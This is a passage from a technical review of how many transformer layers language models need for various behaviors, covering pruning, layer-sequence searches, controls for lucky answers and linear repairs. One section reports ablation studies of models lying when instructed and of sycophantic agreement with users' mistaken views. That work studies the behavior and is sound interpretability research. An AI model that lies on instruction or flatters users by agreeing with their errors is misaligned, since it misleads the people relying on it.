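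Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible, and different training improved some of these scores. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K after a lighter fine-tuning on general instructions, again with answers from the intact model. Mistral reached about 18% with the same approach. Both did better than after the training aimed specifically at GSM8K. The table covers only one choice of layers and one training procedure, so its scores aren't necessarily the best that 24 layers can achieve.

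Shrestha and colleagues report that with the general fine-tuning, Llama kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on writing tasks. The multiple-choice figure isn't corrected for guessing. The next table corrects for it and shows the share of each model's ability that remained after removing layers chosen by Block Influence. MBPP+ is a second programming test.

| Test | Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
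|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 97% | 31% |
| PiQA | Multiple choice | 75% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 70% | 73% |
| XSUM | Writing | 75% | 86% |
| GSM8K | Writing | 76% | 33% |
| HumanEval+ | Writing | 63% | 28% |
| MBPP+ | Writing | 39% | 40% |

After the correction, the divide between choosing an answer and writing one is much less clear on these tests. Llama kept as much of its ability on GSM8K as on PiQA, and Qwen lost about as much on MMLU as on GSM8K. MMLU scores held up best in one model and were among the worst affected in the other, while only programming scores held up poorly in both.

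More training doesn't necessarily restore the lost abilities. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a public model made by removing half of Llama 3.1 8B's layers and training the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as Gromov and colleagues used in their longest healing runs. Shrestha and colleagues report that accuracy on their one-digit arithmetic test fell from 58% in the original model to 13% after pruning, and that further fine-tuning didn't restore the ability. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Minitron scored 23.9%, about half the original's score.

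They treat this case as only suggestive. Minitron's makers removed a larger share of the layers, chose them differently and used other training data. They also reported better results after further training stages, including fine-tuning on math and code, which the public version hadn't gone through. Very large-scale general training evidently doesn't necessarily restore arithmetic, but 16 layers might still be enough with the right training.

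### Truthfulness, confidence and sycophancy

Few studies have deleted layers to test behaviors that matter for AI alignment. Most related work removes parts of layers, generally to find where a behavior arises rather than how many layers it needs.

Truthfulness is easy to mismeasure after parts of a model are deleted. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with state-space components, which also carry information along a text. Removing the state-space components from the first third of the layers cut MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. But the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 22.3% to 24.8%. This rise doesn't show that the model became more honest, because a truthfulness score means little after a deletion unless the model can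 still answer ordinary questions.

Late layers may introduce some false answers. Li, You and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* that hallucinations tend to originate in the deeper layers. Their method reduced hallucinations in several models by blending the output of suspect layers with that of earlier ones, without removing the suspect layers entirely. If so, deleting late layers won't necessarily lower the score for every behavior.

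In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied confidence in eight models with 2 billion to 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 32 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's vector at the end of the question. They then zeroed the attention parts and MLPs of different layers, singly and in random combinations. Largely the same deletions affected accuracy and the probe's confidence.

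The researchers conclude that confidence comes from the same parts of the network as the answer, at least for factual recall. Deletion alone is weak evidence for this, because scrambling the last layer's vector would disrupt both the answer and the probe. They strengthened the case with a second experiment, in which they blanked out the subject of a question and then restored single vectors from the intact run. The vectors that restored the correct answer mostly restored the confidence as well. Both experiments measured confidence with the probe, whose reading may differ from the confidence a model expresses in words.

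*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) has a better control for general damage. It zeroed the MLPs in groups of five neighboring layers, but only at a few filler tokens near the end of the prompt. When the model was told to lie, these deletions sharply reduced lying anywhere in layers 1 to 15, and the model began to tell the truth. The same deletions had much less effect when the model was told to be truthful.

The deletions therefore didn't simply break the model. They may have kept the instruction to lie from affecting the answer, so the model told the truth by default. If so, the experiment located where the model uses the instruction, not a separate ability to lie. It also doesn't show whether lying needs most of those 15 layers or only a few.

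Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, have mostly removed attention heads. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), zeroing a set of heads linked to both sycophancy and lying lowered the rate of agreement by 6.5 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B but made Gemma 2 2B more likely to agree. It had no clear effect on Qwen3 8B, which had agreed every time before the heads were zeroed.

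Heads may also be too small a unit. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed the ten most influential heads together and found that they accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of a whole layer. Deleting the entire layer would remove more of the behavior, but also more of the model's other functions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that zeroing even one head removes any other functions it has, and therefore also checks accuracy on ordinary questions. Any study that deletes whole layers to reduce sycophancy would need this check even more.

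### Where a step happens and how many layers it takes

A sharp drop in performance after deleting one layer shows that the layer does something the model can't easily replace, but it doesn't show how many layers the ability needs. Take three behaviors in a ten-layer model, ignoring the layers that every behavior needs for input and output.

| How the model produces the behavior | Layers with a sharp drop | Layers needed |
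|---|---|---|
| One layer does all the work | 1 | 1 |
| Five layers work in a chain, each using the last one's result | 5 | 5 |
| All ten layers add one unit each, and the answer needs seven units | 0 | 7 |

The third behavior needs the most layers, but no single deletion harms it because nine units are still more than enough. Factual recall could be like the third behavior and calculation like the first. Nepal and colleagues would then have found about the same results, even though recall needed more layers.

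Single deletions can still give a lower limit under one assumption. Suppose that removing additional layers never improves the score. If deleting a certain layer already lowers the score by more than the tolerance, then no smaller set without that layer can be good enough. Every sufficient set must contain all such layers, so

number of critical layers ≤ depth needed

In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting either of the first two layers destroyed coherent text, and deleting layer 15 or 18 ruined its math. Math therefore needs at least four of the model's 32 layers, and trivia needs at least two. The true numbers could be anywhere from these minimums to nearly all 32, and either task could need more than the other.

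Removing more layers can sometimes reduce the damage. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, a model that had already lost six layers scored higher on MMLU after losing three more. A layer may seem critical when removed alone only because a later layer doesn't work properly without it, in which case removing both might do less harm.

AIME24 seems to give a much higher limit on the depth needed, since deleting almost any layer hurt the score. But the test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points, and a drop has to be fairly large to show that a layer is critical. The number of layers counted as critical also depends on how much loss the experimenter accepts.

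## Searching for the fewest layers that still give the answer

Removing the same layers for every question can overstate the depth that a single question needs. Suppose a 32-layer model can answer one question without layers 10 to 13 and another without layers 20 to 23, but needs all the other layers in each case. Each question needs only 28 layers, but no layer can be removed for both. Searching separately for each question avoids this problem and comes closest to directly measuring the depth needed. But the search relies on checking outputs against the right answer, so a lucky guess can count as a success.

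### Choosing a depth for each prompt

Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, ran an early version of this experiment on OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers, and made three shorter versions that ran 12, 8 or 4 evenly spaced layers. They ran all four versions on 7,800 prompts and scored each answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the words of an answer follow a reference answer. An oracle, a procedure given every score in advance, then chose one version for each prompt to maximize the average score within a budget for the average number of layers.

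The full model scored 0.342 and the four-layer version 0.249. The oracle matched the full model with an average of 5.6 layers, using the four-layer version for 69.6% of prompts. Even when the budget allowed all 24 layers for every prompt, it used a shorter version for more than 68% of them.

The 5.6-layer figure applies only to the tokens the model writes. The prompt always went through all 24 layers, and the shorter versions could use the results through attention. So the experiment doesn't show that about six layers are enough to read an instruction and answer it.

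The oracle also benefits from taking the best of several scores, which Glavas and colleagues call its sampling advantage. Suppose the four versions are equally good, and each scores 0.2 or 0.4 on a prompt with equal probability. Each version averages 0.3, but the best of the four scores averages about 0.39, because all four versions score 0.2 on only one prompt in 16. The oracle would appear to find the right depth for each prompt even though depth made no difference. Glavas and colleagues concede that the oracle can outscore even the best possible method that chooses without hindsight.

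To estimate the size of this advantage, they built a second oracle that also picks the best score for each prompt but can't use fewer layers on one prompt in order to use more on another. With a budget of eight layers, the original oracle beat the second by more than the second beat the plain eight-layer version. They attribute the original oracle's lead to matching depth to the prompt. But at that budget the original oracle could choose among four versions and the second between only two, so some of the lead may come from having more scores to pick from.

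### Searching through sequences of layers

*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) searched a far larger set of options, in which a model can skip some layers and repeat others. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) extended the work to other models and analyzed the successful layer sequences in more detail. Both papers leave the weights unchanged.

In a six-layer model, skipping layer 4 and repeating layers 2 and 3 gives the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 5, 6. The model runs a layer seven times but uses only five distinct layers. A sequence is valid for a question if the model answers correctly when it runs its layers in that order. The earlier definition of depth needed allows each layer to run only once, so a valid sequence gives an upper limit on depth needed only if it repeats no layer.

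There are far too many sequences to test them all, so the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a sequence, and the root is the intact model. One round of the search has four steps:

1. Starting at the root, move down the tree by repeatedly choosing the sequence with the highest priority.
2. Edit that sequence by skipping or repeating a block of up to four neighboring layers.
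3. Run the model with the new sequence and give it a reward of 1 for the right answer or 0 for a wrong one.
4. Add the reward to the record of every sequence on the path back to the root.

The priority of a sequence π is

R/v + c · √(ln V / v) − λ · |π|/D

where v is the number of rounds that have passed through the sequence, R is their total reward, V is the number of rounds so far, |π| is the number of layer runs and D is the number of layers in the model. The first term favors sequences that have worked, the second favors those the search has rarely visited, and the third penalizes length. The 2025 paper set λ to 5 and ran 200 rounds per question. In a 36-layer model, a sequence that is four layers shorter then gains about 0.56 in priority, as much as it would from a success rate 56 percentage points higher. The search therefore leans strongly toward short sequences.

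### What the search found

The 2026 paper used DART-Math, a set of math problems in five difficulty levels. The models were prompted to give only the final answer, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. There was a shorter valid sequence of layers for 71.9% of the questions the intact models answered correctly, and a shorter sequence corrected 34.0% of the questions they got wrong.

The next table gives the percentage of questions with at least one valid sequence, depending on which edits the search could use.

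| Model | Difficulty level | Intact model | Skips only | Repeats only | Skips and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 37.7 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 38.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 41.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

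Li and colleagues conclude that harder questions need more complex sequences. In three of their four models, the share of solvable questions that required repeats or skips rose with difficulty. For Qwen3 8B, the table implies that from the easiest level to the hardest, the share requiring repeats rose from 27% to 58% and the share requiring skips rose from 24% to 49%. A need for more depth would not explain why harder questions require more skipping. Another explanation is that the search needs a wider variety of edits to find the right answer when the unedited model is further from producing it.

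Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the study on six models with their own version of the search. In five of the six, most solved questions at every difficulty level had a valid sequence shorter than the full stack. They also examined Li and colleagues' released search code. For the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, it tried only sequences of 24 to 44 layer runs, so it would have missed any ten-layer solution. The search can show that a question has a shorter solution, but it doesn't find the shortest one.

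### Right answers by luck

One right answer is enough to make a sequence valid. If each sequence has probability p of being right by chance, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 92%. With p = 0.01 and 200 tries, the chance is still 87%. A search could therefore "solve" most questions in a benchmark without finding a single sequence that solves them reliably.

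Real tries aren't independent, so a search gets fewer questions right by luck than the formula suggests. Two sequences that differ by one layer often give the same answer. If 50 sequences produce only six different answers, the search has had only six chances to be right. The probability also varies between questions. Suppose it is 0.1 for half of them and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.05, but 50 independent tries would solve only about 50% of the questions.

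Luck can play a large part in the search on questions the intact model gets wrong. Every reward is zero until the first success, so the rewards can't guide the search before then. Li and colleagues' released code starts the search for every question from the same random seed, and Westerhoff and colleagues point out that all the questions the search fails to solve end up with identical trees, which confirms this lack of guidance.

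The 2025 paper's results on ARC, the science exam, look a lot like guessing. The six intact models scored between 24.8% and 76.0% on 500 of the easier questions, and after the search all six scored exactly 95.8%. The base version of OLMoE had started at the level of random guessing. Most ARC questions have four options, and ten independent guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. The identical scores may mean that the scoring made 21 questions impossible to get right and the search found the right option for every other question in every model.

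### Reshuffling the options

Westerhoff and colleagues tested directly whether edited layer sequences succeed by luck, using Qwen3 8B on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The search found a valid edited sequence for 99.2% of the questions. They then reordered the options and reran the shortest valid sequence for each of these questions, because a sequence that worked because the model knew the answer should usually still work.

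| Questions | Sequence | Correct in original order | Correct after reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model was right | Intact | 100% | 70.1% |
| Intact model was right | Edited | 96.8% | 36.6% |
| Intact model was wrong | Intact | 0% | 21.3% |
| Intact model was wrong | Edited | 94.2% | 17.7% |

(The edited sequences start below 100% because small numerical differences between runs changed some answers.)

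The intact model's rows are needed for comparison, because reshuffling changes many of its answers too. On the questions it had originally answered wrong, the edited sequences did slightly worse after reshuffling than the intact model did, so the apparent corrections had brought no lasting benefit. The intact model kept 70% of its originally correct answers after reshuffling, while the edited sequences kept only 37%.

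Some edits made the model favor one letter regardless of the question. Skipping layers 20 to 23 made it answer C on 76% of a set of test questions, and skipping layers 28 to 31 made it answer A on 74%. Because of the bias toward C, the search would count 32 of the 36 layers as enough for most questions whose answer is C.

### How much luck there is in the math results

A math answer is harder to guess than one of ten letters, so the MMLU-Pro result doesn't directly apply to math. But Li and colleagues' math prompt caused a different problem. It told models to put the answer in a box and showed a box containing the word "ANSWER". On Westerhoff and colleagues' questions, Qwen3 8B copied that word 43.8% of the time instead of giving an answer. Adding one solved example, "What is 1+1?", almost eliminated the copying and raised accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7%. With the original prompt, any edit that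 stopped the copying could count as a correction, even if the intact model could already solve the problem.

Fixing the prompt didn't eliminate the search's gains. Qwen3 8B answered about 48% of the easiest questions correctly with its layers intact, while the search found valid layer sequences for 88.5% of them.

Westerhoff and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives some idea of how much extra tries alone can help. They chose five sequences for each model and difficulty level in advance, then ran all five on new questions. At least one was right on 43% of the questions on average, compared with 28% for the intact model's single answer. When the intact model gave five randomly sampled answers, at least one was right on 37%, so extra tries with no change to the layers produced nine of the 15 points gained.

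Many corrections were also fragile. When a sequence that corrected a wrong answer contained several edits, undoing just one of them broke the correction 45% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Corrections were about 1.5 times as common when the original answer was close to the right one, for instance numerically. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that most edits slightly adjust an answer the model had nearly reached, rather than adding new reasoning. But a random disturbance would also be more likely to correct an answer that was nearly right.

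The 71.9% figure depends less on luck than the 34.0% figure. When the intact model is right, removing an unimportant layer usually doesn't change the answer, so a shorter sequence can succeed without luck. But luck can still make the shortest valid sequence shorter than the question requires. Suppose a question needs 28 layers, but any 24-layer sequence has a 5% chance of getting it right by luck. A search that tried 50 such sequences independently would usually report that 24 layers are enough. A longer search would tend to report a still lower number, even though the model was the same.

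### Predicting the sequence without the answer

Li and colleagues didn't control for luck in the search itself. The closest they came was training a small network on the valid sequences to predict a sequence from the question alone, then testing it on new questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the network's first choice raised accuracy over the intact model by 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on difficulty, while the search had raised it by 32 to 47 points.

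The gains were larger in some other models, including 28 points for Qwen2.5 3B at the easiest level. Westerhoff and colleagues found that under Li and colleagues' setup, such a predictor helped only where the prompt had caused formatting failures. Using the same well-chosen layer sequence for every question helped more in that setup. When they used their own search and a prompt that avoided those failures, the trained predictor always chose the intact sequence first.

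In *Dr.LLM*, Heakl, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave each layer a small network that decides whether to skip, run or repeat it. They trained these networks on 4,000 sequences from a similar search. Accuracy on ARC and DART-Math rose by an average of 2.25 percentage points across six models, with 5.0 fewer layer runs per question. That reduction is tiny, because it is the total over every token the model writes, and a long answer can take several hundred tokens.

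We would expect small gains like these if most of the search's successes were luck, but they don't prove it, since a question might have a reliable short sequence of layers that is hard to predict from its wording. Choosing which layers to skip can be hard even with access to a model's internal vectors. The networks that Glavas and colleagues trained to do this did no better when they read the current token's vector than when they received the same constant input every time.

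### Better controls

A useful control would be to search using one wording of a question, then test the sequence it finds on several paraphrases. A sequence that gave the right answer by luck should fail on most of them. The experimenter also has to test the intact model on the paraphrases, since its answer may change with the wording too. For arithmetic, the experimenter could also change the numbers, so that the sequence has to carry out the same kind of calculation rather than produce one particular answer.

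Another control would be to run the same search with a wrong answer as the target. Take questions the intact model gets wrong, and let W be the share for which the search reaches a chosen wrong answer. If a share q of the questions have a sequence that really solves them, and luck solves the others at the rate W, the search's overall success rate S is

S = q + (1 − q) · W, so q = (S − W)/(1 − W)

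If the search reaches the right answer on 70% of questions and the chosen wrong answer on 30%, then q is about 57%. The wrong answers have to be as easy to hit by chance as the right ones. If the right answer is 12 and the chosen wrong answer is 7,319, W will be too low and the method will seem better than it is. On a multiple-choice test, the chosen wrong answer could be one of the wrong options, though some options are more tempting than others.

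A single cut for a whole task already has some of this protection because it has to work on many questions at once. Hinostroza and colleagues' 16-layer version of Llama 3 8B scored 55.6% on MMLU. They had chosen the layers using separate questions, so the kind of luck described here can't explain that score. But a single cut can't show whether some of those questions need far fewer than 16 layers.

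### A sequence that works and the model's own method

A short sequence that passes every control would be good evidence that those layers are enough, but it wouldn't show how the intact model gets the answer. On the earlier Eiffel Tower question, the intact model might identify France first, while the short sequence relies on a direct association between the tower and Paris. Testing both on landmarks outside capital cities would expose the difference, because the shortcut would name the landmark's city instead of the capital.

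The 2025 paper found that layer sequences that corrected a wrong answer tended to be shorter than those that preserved a right one. Li and colleagues interpret this as "overthinking", in which later layers spoil an answer that earlier layers were close to producing. That may happen, but chance would produce the same pattern. Larger cuts disturb the model more and so produce a wider range of answers, which helps only when the usual answer is wrong.

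### Questions that need more depth than the model has

In the 2026 paper, repeating layers solved more questions than skipping them in every model and at every difficulty level. This suggests that some questions need more sequential steps than a single pass provides. Suppose a question requires ten linked lookups and the model has only eight layers that can each perform one. Running each layer at most once would not be enough, but repeating two of those eight might be.

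The evidence for this is mixed. In the 2025 paper, skipping layers did better than repeating them, 16.4% to 8.8%, for the base version of Llama 3 8B at the second-hardest level of DART-Math. A shorter sequence of layers also corrected 34.0% of wrong answers, so those corrections didn't require a deeper model, unless they were luck. Repeating a layer disturbs the model as well as adding depth, which gives the search another way to reach the right answer by chance.

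Using the same edit for every question removes much of this luck. Westerhoff and colleagues found that repeating layers 18 to 22 raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, but they chose that block by testing every possible block on the same questions. For math, they used separate questions to choose one edited layer sequence per difficulty level, and these sequences brought no clear gain in five of the six models. Qwen3 32B gained up to 18 percentage points, but only because the edit made it answer immediately, before it reached the 50-token answer limit.

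Letting that model write a longer response helped far more than editing its layers. On the hardest questions, the edited version of Qwen3 32B got 12.6% right when it answered immediately, while the intact model got 37.0% right when it could write up to 1,024 tokens. Writing tokens lets the model take more steps in sequence than it has layers. Writing may also help in other ways, but this result is better evidence than the search's gains that some questions need more depth than a single pass provides, because it didn't require knowing the answers in advance.

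## Separating the depth one behavior needs from general damage

Deleting layers can lower a model's score on a behavior for two reasons. The deletion may remove computation that the behavior needs, or it may disturb the model so badly that it does worse at almost everything. An experimenter has to separate these effects to measure how much depth the behavior needs, and can't do so from the score on that behavior alone.

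### A matched control

Suppose we want to know how many extra layers a model needs to get from a landmark to a capital, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower question. As a control, we can ask for the capital of France directly. Both questions have the same one-token answer, so a deletion that makes the model worse at producing city names, or at answering questions in general, should hurt both. If the landmark questions fail after much smaller cuts than the country questions, a plausible reason is that they require the extra step of identifying the country.

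The landmark's name should also split into as many tokens as the country's, because the model uses some layers to join the pieces of a word. The intact model should be about equally accurate on both sets of questions. Even then, a deletion may lower accuracy more on one set than on the other without doing more damage to it. Suppose the intact model gets everything right, but the right answer's logit leads the runner-up's by 4 on the country questions and by only 1 on the landmark questions. A deletion that cuts every lead by 2 leaves accuracy on the first set at 100% and lowers it on the second to 0%. Recording the leads as well as the answers would show that both sets were damaged equally.

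Removing layers a few at a time is more informative than making a single cut. If the landmark questions need four more layers than the other set, their leads should start to shrink about four layers sooner. If they are just more fragile, the leads on both sets should shrink together, and only the accuracy curves will separate.

Before looking at any results, the experimenter also has to decide how to remove a layer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied tests that remove everything in a network except a circuit, the part researchers think produces a behavior, and check whether the behavior survives. They found that the scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the removal method. Zeroing a layer's output and replacing it with its average could likewise give different depths for the same behavior.

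### Compounding errors

Two behaviors that need the same depth can differ greatly in accuracy because one requires longer answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an n-token answer right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per token | One-token answer | Five-token answer | Twenty-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.97 | 97% | 86% | 54% |
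| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 12% |

The same loss of accuracy per token lowers scores more on behaviors with longer answers, even if they need no more depth per token. If a deletion lowers accuracy per token from 0.99 to 0.90, a behavior with one-token answers looks robust, while one with twenty-token answers falls from 82% to 12% and seems to have lost layers it needed. To correct for length, one can compute accuracy per token as p = S^(1/n), where S is the score on whole answers and n is the number of tokens in each answer, but this stops working when S is near zero. At 0.70 per token, the model would get a twenty-token answer right less than once in a thousand tries, so a test with a few hundred questions couldn't distinguish 0.70 from 0.50.

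The formula is also only approximate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that a transformer's errors are not independent, because it can attend to what it has already written, and that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes.

A sharp drop after deleting layers could have more than one cause. Researchers had a similar dispute about why emergent abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps may come from all-or-nothing scores, because token-level probabilities improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already acknowledged that such scores can hide gradual progress on long answers, but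 it also found sudden jumps on many classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Avoiding compounding is better than correcting for it. The experimenter can supply the correct answer up to some token and test only the next one. The arithmetic test by Shrestha and colleagues is a simple case, since it checks only the first token of the answer. Compounding therefore can't explain why accuracy on it, averaged over three model families, fell from 72.5% to 29% with a quarter of the layers removed.

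A model can also lose points after it has found the answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that pruned reasoning models often reach the correct answer and then fail to stop writing. The pruning removed individual weights rather than whole layers. With 60% of the weights removed, steering the models without retraining them turned 26% to 44% of the endless solutions into correct ones, depending on the model. Rerunning the unsteered models with another random seed fixed 17%, so steering accounts for only part of the gain.

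Checking whether a model still follows the answer format can show that two equally low scores have different causes. Su and colleagues removed ten of Qwen3 14B's 40 layers in two ways, and both versions scored about 24% on MMLU. One version gave the four answer letters a combined probability of only 0.06 and favored A on 80% of the questions, so it could no longer take the test properly. The other still gave the letters most of the probability and spread its choices among them, so its low score is better evidence that it had lost access to the knowledge.

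### The same layers or the best layers

Even when the same layers are removed for the target and the control, the result can depend entirely on which layers they are. PiQA and WinoGrande, two of the tests that Su and colleagues used, are reasonably well matched. Both offer two options, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 82.5% on PiQA and 73.2% on WinoGrande before any layers are removed. The table shows how much of its margin over guessing the model kept, with the same kind of linear repair in every row.

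| Layers removed | Basis for choosing them | PiQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | Block Influence | 63% | 91% |
| 8 of 32 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 72% | 19% |
| 8 of 32 | Training questions from five tests, including these two | 71% | 76% |
| 12 of 32 | Block Influence | 25% | 61% |
| 12 of 32 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 53% | 22% |
| 12 of 32 | Training questions from five tests, including these two | 47% | 54% |

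Someone who chose layers by Block Influence would conclude that PiQA needs more depth than the other test, but using perplexity would lead them to the opposite conclusion. The difference nearly disappeared when the search took both tests into account.

The depth a behavior needs is the size of the smallest set of layers that suffices for it, so a fair comparison uses the best set found for each behavior. The best sets of 24 layers give 72% for PiQA and 91% for WinoGrande, and the best sets of 20 give 53% and 61%. These figures may be too low, because a search aimed at one test alone could find a better set.

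Removing the same layers for both the behavior and the control makes a different comparison, testing whether those particular layers matter more to one than to the other. An experimenter could run both comparisons by finding the best layers to remove for each, then testing the behavior and the control with each set removed. The final scores should come from new questions, because a set of layers may score well by chance on the questions used to choose it.

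The choice of repair also has to come first. Su and colleagues removed the layers they had selected for repaired models, but without making the repair. Across eight combinations of model and cut, perplexity was about four times as high on average.

### Repairs that add almost no computation

A long healing run can teach a shortened model new things. Some simpler repairs correct the mismatch at the cut without training, so they give a better estimate of how much of the loss was only damage.

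Part of the mismatch is in size. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 before a block of layers and 15 after it, and the next layer adds a vector of length 3. In the intact model, the added vector is a fifth as long as the stream. If the block is deleted, the stream reaches that layer at length 10. The layer still adds a vector of about the same length, because it reads a normalized copy of the stream, so the added vector is now almost a third as long as the stream. Multiplying the stream by 1.5 restores the original proportion.

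*Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this factor for each deleted layer from sample text and builds it into the weights of the earlier layers, so the model runs no extra operations. The factor is the same for every input, so it can't supply a fact or an intermediate result that the missing layers would have computed.

Their method also chooses the layers again after each deletion, which makes its main results hard to interpret. With five of Llama 3 8B's layers removed according to one criterion, the method raised the share of question-answering performance retained from 66% to 91%, but the two versions of the model had lost different layers. Another experiment, which removes seven layers and reports average perplexity on three collections of text, separates the effect of choosing layers again from the effect of the rest of the method.

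| Version of Llama 3 8B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Intact | 8.5 |
| Seven layers removed at once | 58.4 |
| Same layers, with the factors | 37.4 |
| Layers chosen again after each deletion, no factors | 38.4 |
| Layers chosen again, with the factors | 27.2 |

Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so the fall in perplexity from 58.4 to 37.4 makes the recovery look larger than it is. The factors alone reversed between 22% and 24% of the increase in loss that the deletion caused on each collection.

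The mismatch can differ from one entry of the stream to another. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, therefore compute a separate factor for each entry. A complication is that a few tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, have entries above 1,000, so a factor that suits them may not suit ordinary words. Their LinearPatch method first rotates the vector so that these extreme values spread over all entries, then scales it and rotates it back. The whole repair is a single matrix,

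P = H · D · Hᵀ

where H is the rotation and D contains the factors. They tested it on Llama 2 7B with nine of its 32 layers removed. The last column isn't corrected for guessing.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | Question answering retained |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.7 | 100% |
| Nine layers removed | 56.1 | 80.3% |
| With scaling only | 33.7 | 83.6% |
| With the full patch | 30.3 | 84.1% |
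| With the patch trained on 5,000 texts | 19.6 | 88.2% |

The untrained patch mostly corrects scale. Training it to imitate the original model's predictions doubled the improvement in question answering, but the trained patch may also have learned to do some of what the missing layers did.

LinearPatch also shows how much small differences between cuts can matter. In Llama 3 8B, removing one block of seven layers left 84% of question-answering performance, while removing the seven-layer block that starts one layer later left 60%. The patch raised these figures to 88% and 74%, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. With five layers removed, the patch raised performance from 91% to 94%.

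Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM*, go a step further and approximate what each missing layer would have added. They replace layer l with

h + h · A + b

where h is the vector entering the layer. They calculate the matrix A and the constant vector b directly from 256 samples of text, without gradient training. The replacement needs less than 0.25% of a layer's computation. The next table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering tests for Llama 3.1 8B with eight of its 32 layers removed. The intact model scored 71.0%, and guessing would score about 36%.

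| Basis for choosing the layers | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| Block Influence | 57.2% | 61.6% |
| Latest layers except the last | 43.3% | 59.1% |
| Smallest weights | 37.8% | 39.4% |

The scores for the first three cuts differ by 18 percentage points without the correction and by only three with it, so a simple map could fix most of the apparent difference between the cuts. With the fourth cut, the model's score stayed close to chance. In another model, Vicuna 7B, the correction lowered the score from 55.3% to 50.9% when perplexity determined the cut.

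A restored score doesn't always mean that the loss came only from mismatch, because the matrix can also compute something useful. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, layer A adds the "Eiffel Tower" entry to the "France" entry, a real step in finding the answer that the matrix could reproduce exactly. But the matrix works on each token separately, so it can't bring in information from other words as attention does, and it can't carry out the nonlinear operations of an MLP. If an ability returns when the experimenter only rescales the stream, it was almost certainly still there after the deletion. If it returns only with a full matrix, the deleted layers may have computed something it needs, though that computation doesn't require a whole layer.

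A behavior that stays lost after the repair is more likely to need the missing computation, but the repair itself may have failed. Bahri and colleagues tested two versions of the same kind of map on a small Qwen model. The usual version, which rebuilds only what the missing layers would have added to the vector, raised the score from 45.8% to 46.9%. The other version, which rebuilds the whole vector, lowered the score to 37.0%, even though both can represent the same functions.

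To use these repairs with a matched control, the experimenter should apply the same repair to both behaviors and fit it on text unrelated to either. The three papers measure only multiple-choice question answering and text prediction, so it is unclear how much of the arithmetic ability that Shrestha and colleagues found missing would return after such a repair. Chen, Bai and colleagues warn that layer pruning may harm complex reasoning more than it harms some question-answering tasks.

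### Testing the method on networks of known depth

Nobody knows how much depth Llama needs to name a capital, so a measurement of that depth can't be checked. A measurement method could instead be tested on a network built so that the answer is known. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that compiles a readable program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know exactly which steps the network carries out. The paper compares the usual way of developing interpretability tools to designing a microscope lens without ever looking at a familiar object through it.

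Suppose a program has three steps, each needing the result of the previous one, and the compiled network has six layers. Layer 1 does the first step, layers 3 and 4 both do the second, and layer 6 does the third. Layers 2 and 5 do nothing. The program needs a depth of three, and a search over combinations should find that layers 1, 3 and 6 are enough. Deleting one layer at a time would identify only layers 1 and 6 as critical.

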